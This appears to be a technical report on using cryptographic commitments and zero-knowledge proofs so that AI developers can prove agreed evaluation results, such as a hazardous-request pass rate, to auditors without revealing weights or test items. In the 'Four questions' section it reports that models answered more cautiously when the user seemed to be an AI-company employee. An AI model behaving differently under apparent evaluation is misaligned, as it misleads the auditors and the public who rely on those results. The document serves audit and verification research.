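# Cryptographic commitments for selective disclosure of AI evaluation results to auditors

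## The problem of auditing a model that must stay secret

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and for how well their safeguards hold, and people outside the companies increasingly want to check the results. A check by someone other than the developer is called a third-party audit. Selective disclosure is a way to run such an audit on a model that has to stay secret. The developer publishes a short value, called a commitment, that binds the developer to specific model weights or test results without revealing them. Later the developer proves to the auditor one fact they agreed on in advance, such as a pass rate, and everything else stays hidden. Some of the cryptographic tools need another party, here called the authority, to generate parameters or issue keys, and then part of the guarantee depends on that party's honesty.

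### Why the developer hides and the auditor doubts

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists weights, proprietary training data and detailed security documents among the assets that law or custom often protects. The reasons for secrecy include safety as well as commerce. A transcript in which a model fails a test on hazardous requests contains both the hazardous answer and the wording that produced it. Test items published on the open web can also end up in the training data of later models, by accident or because somebody wants a better score. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats this contamination as a serious threat to the reliability of standard benchmarks. Auditors therefore want some secrecy too, at least for their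 own tests.

If the developer withholds all of this and announces only a score, the auditor does not know under what conditions the test ran, how many times it ran, or whether somebody softened or dropped a bad finding. The company that reports the score also decides on the release and profits from it, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to sign off early. This is unsatisfactory even if nobody suspects fraud, because a company can run a test several times and report the best run without telling an outright lie.

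### A third party with full access

The usual answer is to let a trusted outsider see what is secret and publish only conclusions, though how much the outsider sees varies a good deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator see all the internals and retrain the model. The paper's three proposed access levels, AL1 to AL3, pair these kinds, in order, with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested the model.

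Each additional level of access gives a thief more information to exploit. A thief can sometimes infer a model's unpublished internal dimensions from its next-word probabilities alone. Evaluators often get black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits instead, by how much confidence the result deserves. Their costs are loose estimates.

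| AI Assurance Level | Typical access | Rough cost in dollars | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents | 300,000 to 600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of logs, staff interviews | 1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several million a year | Compromised monitoring, collusion between parties |
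| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of weights, hardware and sites, with tamper-evident logs | Several million a year | Entirely new evasion techniques |

As of January 2026, AAL-1 was achievable. At that level, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. The two levels meant to catch deliberate deception were not yet feasible.

A recent arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to the full-access ideal. In October 2026, the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic compared the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes that customer data, legally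 privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters account published in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside one laboratory could carry what they learned to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Another source told Reuters of a deeper problem, which no contract can remove: what a company regards as its crucial intellectual property can be the information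 an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that suitable third-party auditors are rare because they need specialised expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides. METR, for example, sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that embedding auditors among a company's employees invites "cultural capture". Companies also mostly choose their own reviewers, though since April 2026 Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, approve the choice.

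So far, legislation has dealt more with auditors' independence than with their access. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California acts of September 2026 that require auditors to register and bar anyone from auditing work they were materially responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. The acts do not require developers to undergo an audit. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits of the largest companies, and OpenAI supports that requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

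### The parties and what each wants

The developer wants credit for good results without revealing the model, the test items or the list of failures. An honest developer also wants the process to be hard to fake, since otherwise a careless competitor can make the same claim with less effort.

The auditor wants assurance about the agreed property that holds even if the developer is dishonest. With full access, the auditor gets this by inspecting the model. Selective disclosure suits an auditor who is allowed to see almost nothing and must get the same assurance from a proof, though for a much narrower claim.

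Unlike the trusted outsider in the last section, the authority does not evaluate the model and can do its job without seeing any test results. A government testing institute or a standards body could fill the role, or several organisations could share it. It should have no stake in the outcome. Its task is small, but in some schemes it holds a secret that would let it read what the developer has encrypted or help someone prove a false statement, so its honesty matters.

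The public, including customers, insurers, investors and governments, has to rely on a conclusion whose evidence it cannot inspect. For example, in an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's evidence included five passages that are blacked out in the published report, a draft internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Readers must rely on METR's judgment about whether those passages support the conclusion. A cryptographic proof can do better in this one respect, if anyone with the published values can check it.

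### A running example

This report uses one small example throughout. A developer tests a model on four suites of 256 items each, 1,024 items in total, and records one bit per item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The record, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_{1024})$, fits in 128 bytes. Its first 256 bits are the results of the hazardous-request suite, where a pass means that the model did not give dangerous help.

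Developer and auditor have agreed to reveal whether there are at least 244 passes in the hazardous-request suite. As a function of the record, the agreed property is

$$f(x) = 1 \text{ if } x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{256} \ge 244, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The threshold is a pass rate of about 95.3%, which allows up to 12 failures. The auditor should learn only the value of $f(x)$, and not the exact count, the results of the other three suites, or, most importantly, which items failed. An attacker could use the list of failed items to target the model's weaknesses.

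### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing one bit of the file gives a string that looks unrelated, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string. If the developer publishes the hash of the 128-byte record on Monday and produces a different record on Friday, the new record's hash will not match the published one.

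However, a bare hash may fail to hide the data. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of only the 256 hazardous-request bits, and the model failed at most two items. There are only 1 + 256 + 32,640 = 32,897 such records, and an ordinary laptop can hash all of them almost instantly and find the match. Weights have the same weakness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a method for proving facts about the training of a language model, points out that a row of coarsely rounded weights has such a small range that an auditor could confirm a guess about a particular row.

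To keep the auditor from recovering the record by guessing, the developer draws a random string $r$ of, say, 256 bits, keeps it secret, and publishes the commitment $c = H(r \,\|\, x)$, the hash of $r$ followed by the record $x$. The commitment is binding if the developer cannot find a second record and random string that also produce $c$. It is hiding if the auditor can learn nothing about $x$ from $c$; an auditor who tries all 32,897 guesses now has to guess $r$ as well, which is infeasible. To open the commitment, the developer reveals $x$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the hash. This reveals all 1,024 bits of the record, far more than the auditor needs. A functional commitment avoids this because the developer can open it to $f(x)$ alone.

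Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. A developer could encrypt the record $x$ with the auditor's public key, which would hide it from eavesdroppers but let the auditor read all of it. Functional encryption instead allows secret keys that each reveal only one function of the data.

The holder of a secret key can use it to create a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. An auditor might sign the commitment $c$ together with the date it arrived, so that the developer cannot later claim to have sent a different one. A signed message can still be false, so a developer's signature under "250 passes" proves only that the developer made that claim.

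A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. In the example, the statement is that the developer knows some $r$ and $x$ that hash to the published $c$, and that at least 244 of the first 256 bits of $x$ are 1. A developer whose record has 243 passes cannot feasibly make a proof that the auditor will accept, and the auditor cannot tell from an accepted proof whether the count was 244 or 256.

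### Four questions

An auditor who receives such a proof has to ask four questions about it, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

1. Did anyone change the data after the commitment? If the record had 240 passes, the developer might like to turn four zeros into ones before the auditor calls. A binding commitment prevents this. It does nothing about edits the developer made beforehand.
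2. Did the developer compute the property correctly? The committed record may be untouched and the developer may still report the count from an easier suite, or simply lie about the total. Functional commitments and zero-knowledge proofs deal with this.
3. Did the committed model produce the results? A developer can type 1,024 ones into a file without running any model at all, commit to the file, and prove with perfect honesty that it contains at least 244 passes. Ruling this out takes a proof about the running of the model, or special hardware that vouches for it.
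4. Does the property mean what the auditor thinks it means? The suite may be too easy, or the developer may have run it many times and committed to the best result.

Answering the third question takes most of the computation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through a case from finance, in which an institution proves to an auditing company, without revealing the model's parameters, that its credit risk scores came from the approved model. This gives the auditor evidence that the committed model produced a given score, but not that the model judges credit well.

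Cryptography helps least with the fourth question, which may well be the most important. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) observes that assessors still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure. Results can also depend on who appears to be running the test. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent user, and that the models answered somewhat more cautiously when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a model that truly passes 250 tests with a tester it recognises might not pass as many with an unfamiliar user.

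### The call for verifiable audits

Reuel and colleagues call for verifiable audits, which would attest to both how an audit was conducted and what it found. These could help developers, auditors and governments trust one another's claims, and let users check that the model they are using passed. Their open research questions include whether zero-knowledge proofs can show that a model meets a required criterion without disclosing its architecture, and how to verify that the audited version is the one in use.

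They also sketch a procedure in which the developer loads the model and its surrounding software into a cluster of secure processors. The auditor studies it there, then requests a certificate of exactly what the cluster was running, which goes into a public registry. Later, a user can request a certificate with each answer the model gives, and if the developer has changed anything, the two certificates will not match. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses: developers may update models more often than auditors can audit them, the computing overhead is large, and it is unclear how well the procedure would prevent an auditor from stealing the weights.

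States also want audits that protect secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explores ways to check that large-scale AI development follows agreed rules while protecting state secrets, personal data and corporate property. For a single company, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say an audit should release only the results for properties that both sides agreed on. They rule out secure multi-party computation, an older method in which several parties compute a result jointly while each keeps its own data hidden. They roughly estimate that a version that withstands cheating participants could need up to 5 petabytes of communication to train a small eight-layer image network, at a cost of about 450,000 dollars. Their own system uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to keep the weights and training data secret, but it reveals the model's architecture, which is one of the few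 things that Anthropic would not show even to METR.

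## Committing to model weights and to evaluation results

A commitment fixes only the bytes that went into it. The developer in the running example could commit to the weights, the 1,024 results, or much more, so the auditor needs to know what the developer committed to before relying on any later proof.

### What a commitment can cover

The weights file is the obvious thing to commit to. Its hash depends on every number in the file, so one further step of training would change the hash. Saving the same numbers in another file format would change it too, so the developer and auditor have to agree on an exact encoding first. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes checking model outputs by random sampling, notes that a commitment is tied to particular weights and not to the name a company sells them under. If the company registers its own model, somebody else has to confirm that the name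 refers to those weights.

Companies often save money by running a model with its weights rounded to fewer bits, which is called quantization. The quantized file has a different hash, and the quantized model may answer some questions differently. Proof systems can add another copy, because zero-knowledge proofs work most easily with whole numbers. *zkLLMPoT* multiplies each weight by a public scale, rounds it to an integer and commits to the result, so its proofs are about the integer copy. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that customers never use such a copy, and that it can diverge from the deployed model on long texts or when two possible next words are nearly tied. Song's system commits both to the deployed weights, bit for bit, and to a decoded copy for use in proofs. The developer then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the copy was decoded correctly from the deployed weights.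 For Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with about 600 million parameters, this proof took an hour to make on a consumer graphics card and a minute to check.

Besides the weights, a model's answer depends on the hidden instructions placed before the user's question (the system prompt), the templates that format the conversation and the rule for choosing each next word. Song's commitment includes these. *Sable* (2026), another proof system for language models, uses one hash for the weights and another for the model's configuration and constants. Safety filters are easy to forget because they are often separate models. Song leaves them out of the first version but suggests that a developer could commit to each one separately. A filter could decide the result of the hazardous-request suite. If it blocked 20 requests that the model would have answered, the same weights would fail without it.

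The developer can also commit to more than a pass/fail bit for each test item. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model's entire input, including the system prompt and scoring rubric, and, separately, its output. A developer who does the same for every test item can later show why a given item counted as a pass. If the commitment holds only the pass/fail bits, the developer can make up a transcript afterwards to match them.

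A commitment to the test items stops anyone from swapping in an easier test, but a developer who sees the items before fixing the weights can still train on them. In zkLLMPoT, the developer therefore commits to the weights before the auditor sends the test sequences. An auditor with a private test can commit to it at the start, as evidence of not having tailored it to this model. In nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, a draft standard, a benchmark's author commits to, for example, 500 test cases at once, and a public random value that appears later selects which ones to reveal, so the author cannot show only the flattering examples.

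### A Merkle tree over the 1,024 results

If the developer commits to the whole record with a single hash, opening that commitment reveals every result. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes of the individual results into one hash, lets the developer open one result at a time. It is the simplest vector commitment, meaning a commitment to a list that the committer can open at one position without revealing the other entries. The developer builds the tree as follows.

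1. For each item $i$, draw a fresh random string $r_i$ of 256 bits, called a salt, and compute a leaf $\ell_i = H(\text{leaf} \,\|\, i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, x_i)$.
2. Hash the leaves in neighbouring pairs, so that $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ give $H(\text{node} \,\|\, \ell_1 \,\|\, \ell_2)$. This leaves 512 hashes.
3. Pair and hash those in the same way to get 256, then 128, and so on. After ten rounds there is one hash left, the root.
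4. Publish the root, which is 32 bytes long.

The fixed tags "leaf" and "node" prevent anyone from passing off a hash from inside the tree as an evaluation result. Building the tree takes 2,047 hashes, a trivial amount of computation.

To open result 7, the developer sends the bit $x_7$, its salt $r_7$ and the ten hashes needed to get from the leaf to the root. These are leaf 8 and the nodes covering results 5 to 6, 1 to 4, 9 to 16, 17 to 32, and so on up to 513 to 1,024. At 32 bytes each, they total 320 bytes. The auditor computes leaf 7, combines it with each of the ten hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the published root. To change $x_7$ after publishing the root, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

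The agreed property, however, is about a count. To prove the number of passes in the hazardous-request suite with this tree, the developer has to open all 256 results. This takes only about 8.3 kilobytes, because the first 256 leaves fill exactly a quarter of the tree. The auditor can rebuild that quarter from the bits and salts, and needs only two more hashes to reach the root. But opening the results also shows the auditor which items failed.

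If the developer only has to show that the count is at least 244, it can open 244 passes. This is only a partial solution, because every failure is then among the 12 results left closed, and an attacker can narrow the search to those. Adding a 1,025th leaf that reads "250 passes" does not help either, since nothing in the tree connects that number to the bits. Proving a count without revealing the individual results requires a functional commitment or a zero-knowledge proof.

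A plain tree is better suited to spot checks. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying training runs, has the person training a model record a Merkle root over saved stages of the run. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, determines which stages a verifier will recompute. An auditor could spot-check test results the same way if the leaves included hashes of the transcripts. If the developer had marked 12 failures among the 256 as passes, 50 random openings would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them, but the auditor would have to read 50 transcripts of hazardous requests to find it.

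### Blinding data that others can guess

The salts in step 1 are essential. Without them, a leaf for a known position has only two possible values, and anyone can compute both. If the developer opened result 7, the hash of leaf 8 would reveal result 8 too. The node over results 17 to 32 covers 16 bits, or 65,536 combinations, and the node over results 33 to 64 covers about 4.3 billion, which a graphics card can still easily search. Larger groups can be guessed too, because most items pass.

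Each leaf needs its own salt, because the first opening would reveal a salt shared by the whole tree and expose all the other leaves. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a guide for software developers, requires a random salt of at least 128 bits for each value and forbids reusing it. The IETF, which sets internet standards, also prescribes salted hashes in its format for digital credentials whose holder reveals only some of the fields. Song salts the root too, because an empty response would otherwise produce a tree of fixed padding with a predictable root.

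Weights need the same care. A row of 2,000 weights with 16 possible values each has far too many combinations to search. But an auditor who thinks that the developer started from a public model can take that model's rows, compute their commitments and look for matches. zkLLMPoT treats the weights as a matrix $M$ and, before blinding, would commit to row $i$ as

$$C_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, g_j,$$

where the $g_j$ are public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which adding points is easy and working backwards from the sum is infeasible. This is a Pedersen commitment without its random part, so the same row always gives the same $C_i$. The remedy is to draw a fresh random number $\rho_i$ for each row and add a multiple of one more public point $h$:

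$$C_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, g_j + \rho_i h.$$

Every value of $C_i$ is now equally likely whatever the row contains, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the row. Binding still depends on the computational assumption that the developer does not know how the public points relate to one another.

Commitments of this kind take more computation than an ordinary hash but are easier to use in later proofs. On one A100 data-centre processor, zkLLMPoT needed 138 to 206 seconds to commit to models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the time grew roughly in proportion to model size. At that rate, committing to a model of 100 billion parameters would take about three and a half to four hours, once for each version. Some systems do not yet hide their data. Sable, for example, reserves a 256-bit salt for a hiding mode but sets it to zero in its current proofs.

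### Dates and new versions

A commitment doesn't show when it was made, so someone besides the developer should also date it. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) timestamped its study files with two independent services, which receive only each file's hash, not the file. One is a commercial authority that signs the hash together with the time, under the RFC 3161 standard. The other, OpenTimestamps, places the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that nobody involved in the study controls.

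A time-stamp proves only that a file existed by a certain moment. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that the plan for each step of the study was hashed and submitted for time-stamping, but for three steps the Bitcoin block arrived 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only the team's own logs show that the plan came first. Waiting for the block before starting each step would have avoided this. Even a developer who waits could have done an earlier run in private. An auditor can rule that out by supplying something the run needs, such as fresh test items, after receiving the commitment.

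Every change to the model requires a new commitment. Song reduces the work for small changes by combining separate commitments to the weights and to the hidden prompts and sampling key into a single public identifier. When the developer edits a prompt, only the second commitment changes, although the current version of the system still has to repeat its setup proof. The edit also changes the identifier, and the audit result is tied to the old one, so the developer and auditor have to agree beforehand on which changes require a new test. Each new commitment also needs fresh salts. If a developer committed to a model layer by layer and reused the salts, unchanged layers would produce the same hashes, and a competitor could see which layers the developer had retrained.

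### Checking the model that users get

After an audit, the developer could serve a different model from the one approved. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes commitments as the standard cryptographic tool against this. The developer publishes a commitment to the model during the audit and later proves in zero knowledge that each answer came from the committed model. A user then only has to check the proof and compare its commitment with the one in the audit report.

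The replacement may be a reduced version of the same model. Song lists changes that would save a provider money and that customers would hardly notice, including coarser rounding, skipped layers, a shorter memory of the conversation, less reasoning time and stored answers to similar questions. None of these could be detected from a hash of the weights without evidence about the computation.

A signature is the easiest evidence to produce. An internet draft by Sharif proposes a signed chain that links each output to a model version, its training data and the way the company deployed it. Song's objection to signed receipts, that the signer is the party whose cheating the user wants to detect, also applies here. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), attested hardware hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash, so the user has to trust the hardware's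 maker instead.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on surprise audits instead. The provider publishes a hash commitment to its reference model. With every answer, it also returns a commitment to the scores that the running model gave to the possible next words. An auditor poses as an ordinary user and sends questions, then reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer. By then the provider can no longer change the scores. The provider must store about 1 kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word), even for the largest open-source models.

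For auditors who cannot get proofs, Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to compare the audited model with the deployed one. This is less exact than a commitment but requires little from the developer.

### Arc: one chain from training data to prediction

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) extends the use of commitments across the whole life of a model. The setting is a group of organisations, such as banks building a joint credit model, that want to train on one another's data without seeing it. If a customer asks months later why the model rejected an application, the banks would have to supply their data and model again for the audit, and any of them could secretly supply something different. The paper's framework, Arc, uses receipts to prevent this substitution.

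During training, each data owner commits to its data. The training computers commit to the finished model and the random numbers they used, and they and the data owners sign the full list of commitments. When a customer gets a prediction, the receipt grows to include commitments to the customer's input and the answer. In an audit, the customer presents the receipt, the data owners and training computers enter their data and model again, and Arc checks everything against the commitments before it computes the audit function. That function might estimate which data owner most influenced a bad prediction. If something does not match, Arc identifies the party at fault.

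The comparison has to happen while the data stays hidden, and this is where Arc saves most of its time. It uses secure multi-party computation, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues ruled out for audits because of its cost. Recomputing a hash in this setting is slow because hash functions need many steps in which the parties must exchange messages. Arc instead treats the data $x_1, \dots, x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial

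$$g(z) = x_1 z + x_2 z^2 + \dots + x_d z^d,$$

and the owner commits to $g$. At the audit, the parties draw a random number $\beta$ and compute $g(\beta)$ from the data that the owner has just entered, adding a random mask so that the value reveals nothing. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial, with the same mask, has that value at $\beta$. Two different polynomials of this form agree at no more than $d$ points out of more than $2^{250}$, so altered data will almost certainly fail. The parties can do nearly all of the arithmetic without communicating.

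Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc's check with recomputing a SHA-3 hash and with making a separate Pedersen commitment to every number. The times below are for one pass through the training data, with three computers that all follow the protocol on a fast local network. Some of the longest times are extrapolated.

| Model and number of parameters | Private training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
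|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| LeNet, 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| AlexNet variant, 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT, 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

The checks on a prediction take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, or between a few seconds and a few minutes. A customer's receipt is 720 bytes whatever the size of the model, whereas separate commitments would take 11 gigabytes for BERT.

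The first column of times suggests that scale will be a problem, since 85 million parameters is tiny by current standards. Arc's division of trust also suits a group of banks better than a single AI developer. If one company owns the data, trains the model and runs it, there is no honest partner to vouch for the computation, so Arc needs explicit proofs of training and of each prediction. Even with these proofs, the company could train a second model in private and issue valid receipts for it. The receipts would show that the data, model and prediction belong together, but not that they were the only set the company had made.

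### Escrow with a scheduled reveal

Some secrets lose their value with time, so a developer could promise to reveal a model later. The developer could include a hash in the name of every deployed version, record the complete safety tests inside attested hardware, and place the exact model with an escrow holder. The reveal could happen on a set date, or once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks. Outsiders could then rerun the tests and compare the transcripts, and expecting this check gives the developer a reason to be honest now.

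The holder should recompute the commitment when the model arrives, because otherwise the developer could deposit a worthless file without anyone noticing for years. To do this, the holder must be able to read the weights, which makes the holder a target for thieves. An encrypted deposit is safer, but the developer then has to prove that it contains the right model. The deposit must also include the salt, because without it nobody can match the model to its commitment. Rerunning the tests is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware unless the developer has arranged for repeatable results. With a trigger based on risk, someone must also decide when the condition has been met, and the developer will usually prefer to wait.

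### Committing to the pass mark

In the running example, the threshold of 244 means little if the developer chose it after counting 245 passes. PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, is an open format for fixing such choices in advance. According to its funding page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, the developer writes nine fields into a file before the test, including the measure, the threshold, the dataset and the random seed. The developer then hashes the file with SHA-256 and obtains a timestamp. Anyone can later check the reported result against the file, and the check returns pass, fail or tampered.

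According to the software's page on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, the receipt does not show that the run took place after the time-stamp or that the result is true. A developer can also run the test privately and register a threshold only once the outcome looks good. PRML's creator says the main technical gap is the lack of a link to evidence from the run.

Something like PRML does seem to be needed. Singapore's AI assurance programme asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, yet PRML's creator read all 29 of its published case studies and could work out the decision rule in only three. Almost no one has adopted the format so far. An assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, which may be enough for clients who trust the firm. PRML is also the work of one person, who wrote all four versions of the software and is seeking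 money for an outside review through Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*. One question for the reviewer is whether a commitment is binding, meaning that it cannot open to two different sets of criteria.

Fixing the threshold is not enough if the developer can repeat the test. Suppose a model has a 93% chance of passing each item, independently of the others. It will reach 244 passes in a single run about 9% of the time, but in at least one of ten runs about 60% of the time. The developer could commit to all ten records and open only the best. The protocol for auditing AI research agents in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) therefore registers more than a threshold before the run, including the tools, budgets, stopping and selection rules, and statistical analysis. Each attempt also uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if the developer abandons it.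 For the hazardous-request suite, developer and auditor could number the permitted runs in advance and count any missing record as a failure.

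## Revealing a function of committed data

A functional commitment can prove the total, which a Merkle tree cannot do. The developer commits to the record $x$ once and later reveals $f(x)$, the value of an agreed function, with a short proof that the value is correct. The formal definition comes from *Functional Commitment Schemes* by Libert, Ramanna and Yung (2016).

### The definition

A functional commitment consists of four algorithms.

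1. The authority runs Setup, which takes the length of the record and outputs public parameters. In many schemes it also produces a trapdoor, a secret that would let its holder prove false values.
2. The developer runs Commit on the record $x$. This gives a commitment $c$ to publish and some private data to keep, such as the random numbers that went into $c$.
3. The developer runs Open on the private data and a function $f$, and gets a proof $\pi$ that $f(x) = y$.
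4. The auditor runs Verify on $c$, $f$, $y$ and $\pi$, and accepts or rejects. The auditor never needs $x$.

The scheme is correct if the auditor always accepts an honest proof. Both $c$ and $\pi$ should be much shorter than the record. Binding takes a new form, called function binding, which Libert and colleagues define as a game. An attacker receives the public parameters but not the trapdoor, and wins by producing one commitment, one function and acceptable proofs of two different values for that function. The attacker makes the commitment, as a dishonest developer would.

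Many published schemes come with a proof of binding but not of hiding. *Functional Commitments for All Functions, with Transparent Setup and from SIS* (de Castro and Peikert, 2023) omits hiding because applications often don't need it and standard techniques can usually add it. Selective disclosure does need it, since a leak from $c$ or $\pi$ could give the auditor the list of failed items. The scheme of Libert and colleagues is perfectly hiding, meaning that $c$ has the same probability distribution whatever the record. That definition doesn't cover $\pi$, which the auditor also receives, so a developer choosing a scheme should check that its security proof covers $c$ and $\pi$ together.

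Function binding prevents two different answers to the same question, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers to different questions come from a single record. Wee and Wu's *Lattice-Based Functional Commitments* discusses a stronger property, extractability, which means roughly that anyone able to produce an acceptable commitment and proof must also have a record $x$ with $f(x) = y$.

### Hiding the data or hiding the function

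Libert and colleagues keep the data secret and make the function public. This suits stored evaluation results, where the 1,024 bits stay hidden and everyone knows that the function counts passes. In *Efficient Functional Commitments*, Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir (2021) instead have the committer fix a secret function and later prove its value at a public input. This suits model weights, because a model with fixed weights and a fixed rule for choosing words is a function from prompts to answers. The auditor sends a prompt, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that the committed model gives it.

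Boneh and colleagues consider bail decisions, credit scores, online rankings and proprietary software, where people want to know that the operator applies the same secret rule to everyone. Mohnblatt's *Functional Commitments* adds the example of an examiner who commits to a secret marking scheme for a multiple-choice exam and later shows that every candidate faced the same one, though the scheme could still be unfair. An evaluator could commit to an automatic grader for AI tests in the same way. *Revealable Functional Commitments* extends the idea to partial disclosure, so that a credit bureau could publish part of its scoring function and hide the rest. A developer might want to do this with a model's architecture and weights.

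When only the function is secret, however, the auditor sees every input and output. A developer who also wants to hide transcripts of hazardous answers must keep the data secret too.

A sufficiently powerful scheme of either kind can also serve as the other. De Castro and Peikert use a universal function, which takes a program and some data and runs the program on the data. The committer can then fix either the program or the data and treat the other as the public input.

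### The pass count as a weighted sum

Let $a$ be a list of 256 ones followed by 768 zeros. The number of passes in the hazardous-request suite is then the inner product

$$\langle a, x \rangle = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + \dots + a_{1024} x_{1024},$$

which is a linear function of the record. A different $a$ would count another suite, or give serious failures more weight. The scheme of Libert and colleagues can open one commitment to any such sum, and its proof stays the same size however long the record is. *FlexProofs* (2026) describes a linear scheme with batch openings, in which one proof covers several sums over the same committed list. An auditor who wanted a count for each of the four suites could use something similar.

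An older scheme is easier to follow. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010), showed how to commit to a polynomial and prove its value at one point. To get a pass count out of this, the developer can commit to each suite separately and use the results as coefficients:

$$\varphi(X) = x_1 + x_2 X + x_3 X^2 + \dots + x_{256} X^{255}.$$

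At $X = 1$ every power of $X$ equals 1, so $\varphi(1)$ is the number of passes.

The scheme uses the same elliptic-curve setting as Pedersen commitments. Here $g$ is a public element of a group of large prime order $p$, and we write group elements as powers $g^s$. The scheme also needs a pairing, a map $e$ with $e(g^s, g^t) = e(g,g)^{st}$, which lets a checker multiply two hidden exponents once.

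1. In Setup, the authority picks a secret number $\alpha$, publishes $g, g^{\alpha}, g^{\alpha^2}, \dots, g^{\alpha^{255}}$, and destroys $\alpha$.
2. To commit, the developer combines the published powers into $C = g^{\varphi(\alpha)}$. This doesn't require knowing $\alpha$.
3. To open the count $y = \varphi(1)$, the developer divides: $\psi(X) = \dfrac{\varphi(X) - y}{X - 1}$. The division leaves no remainder exactly when $\varphi(1) = y$. The proof is the single element $w = g^{\psi(\alpha)}$.
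4. The auditor checks that $e(C, g) = e(w,\, g^{\alpha}/g) \cdot e(g,g)^{y}$.

The last equation holds when the exponents match, that is, when $\varphi(\alpha) = \psi(\alpha)(\alpha - 1) + y$. In effect, the auditor tests the division at one secret point.

Suppose that a developer could prove two different counts, $y$ with $w$ and $y'$ with $w'$. Dividing one check by the other gives

$$\left(w / w'\right)^{1/(y' - y)} = g^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

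The developer would then have computed $g^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ from the published powers alone, which the security proof assumes is infeasible. But anyone who kept $\alpha$ could prove any count $y$ by setting $w = (C / g^{y})^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$. Kate and colleagues therefore have Setup run by a trusted authority or by several parties jointly.

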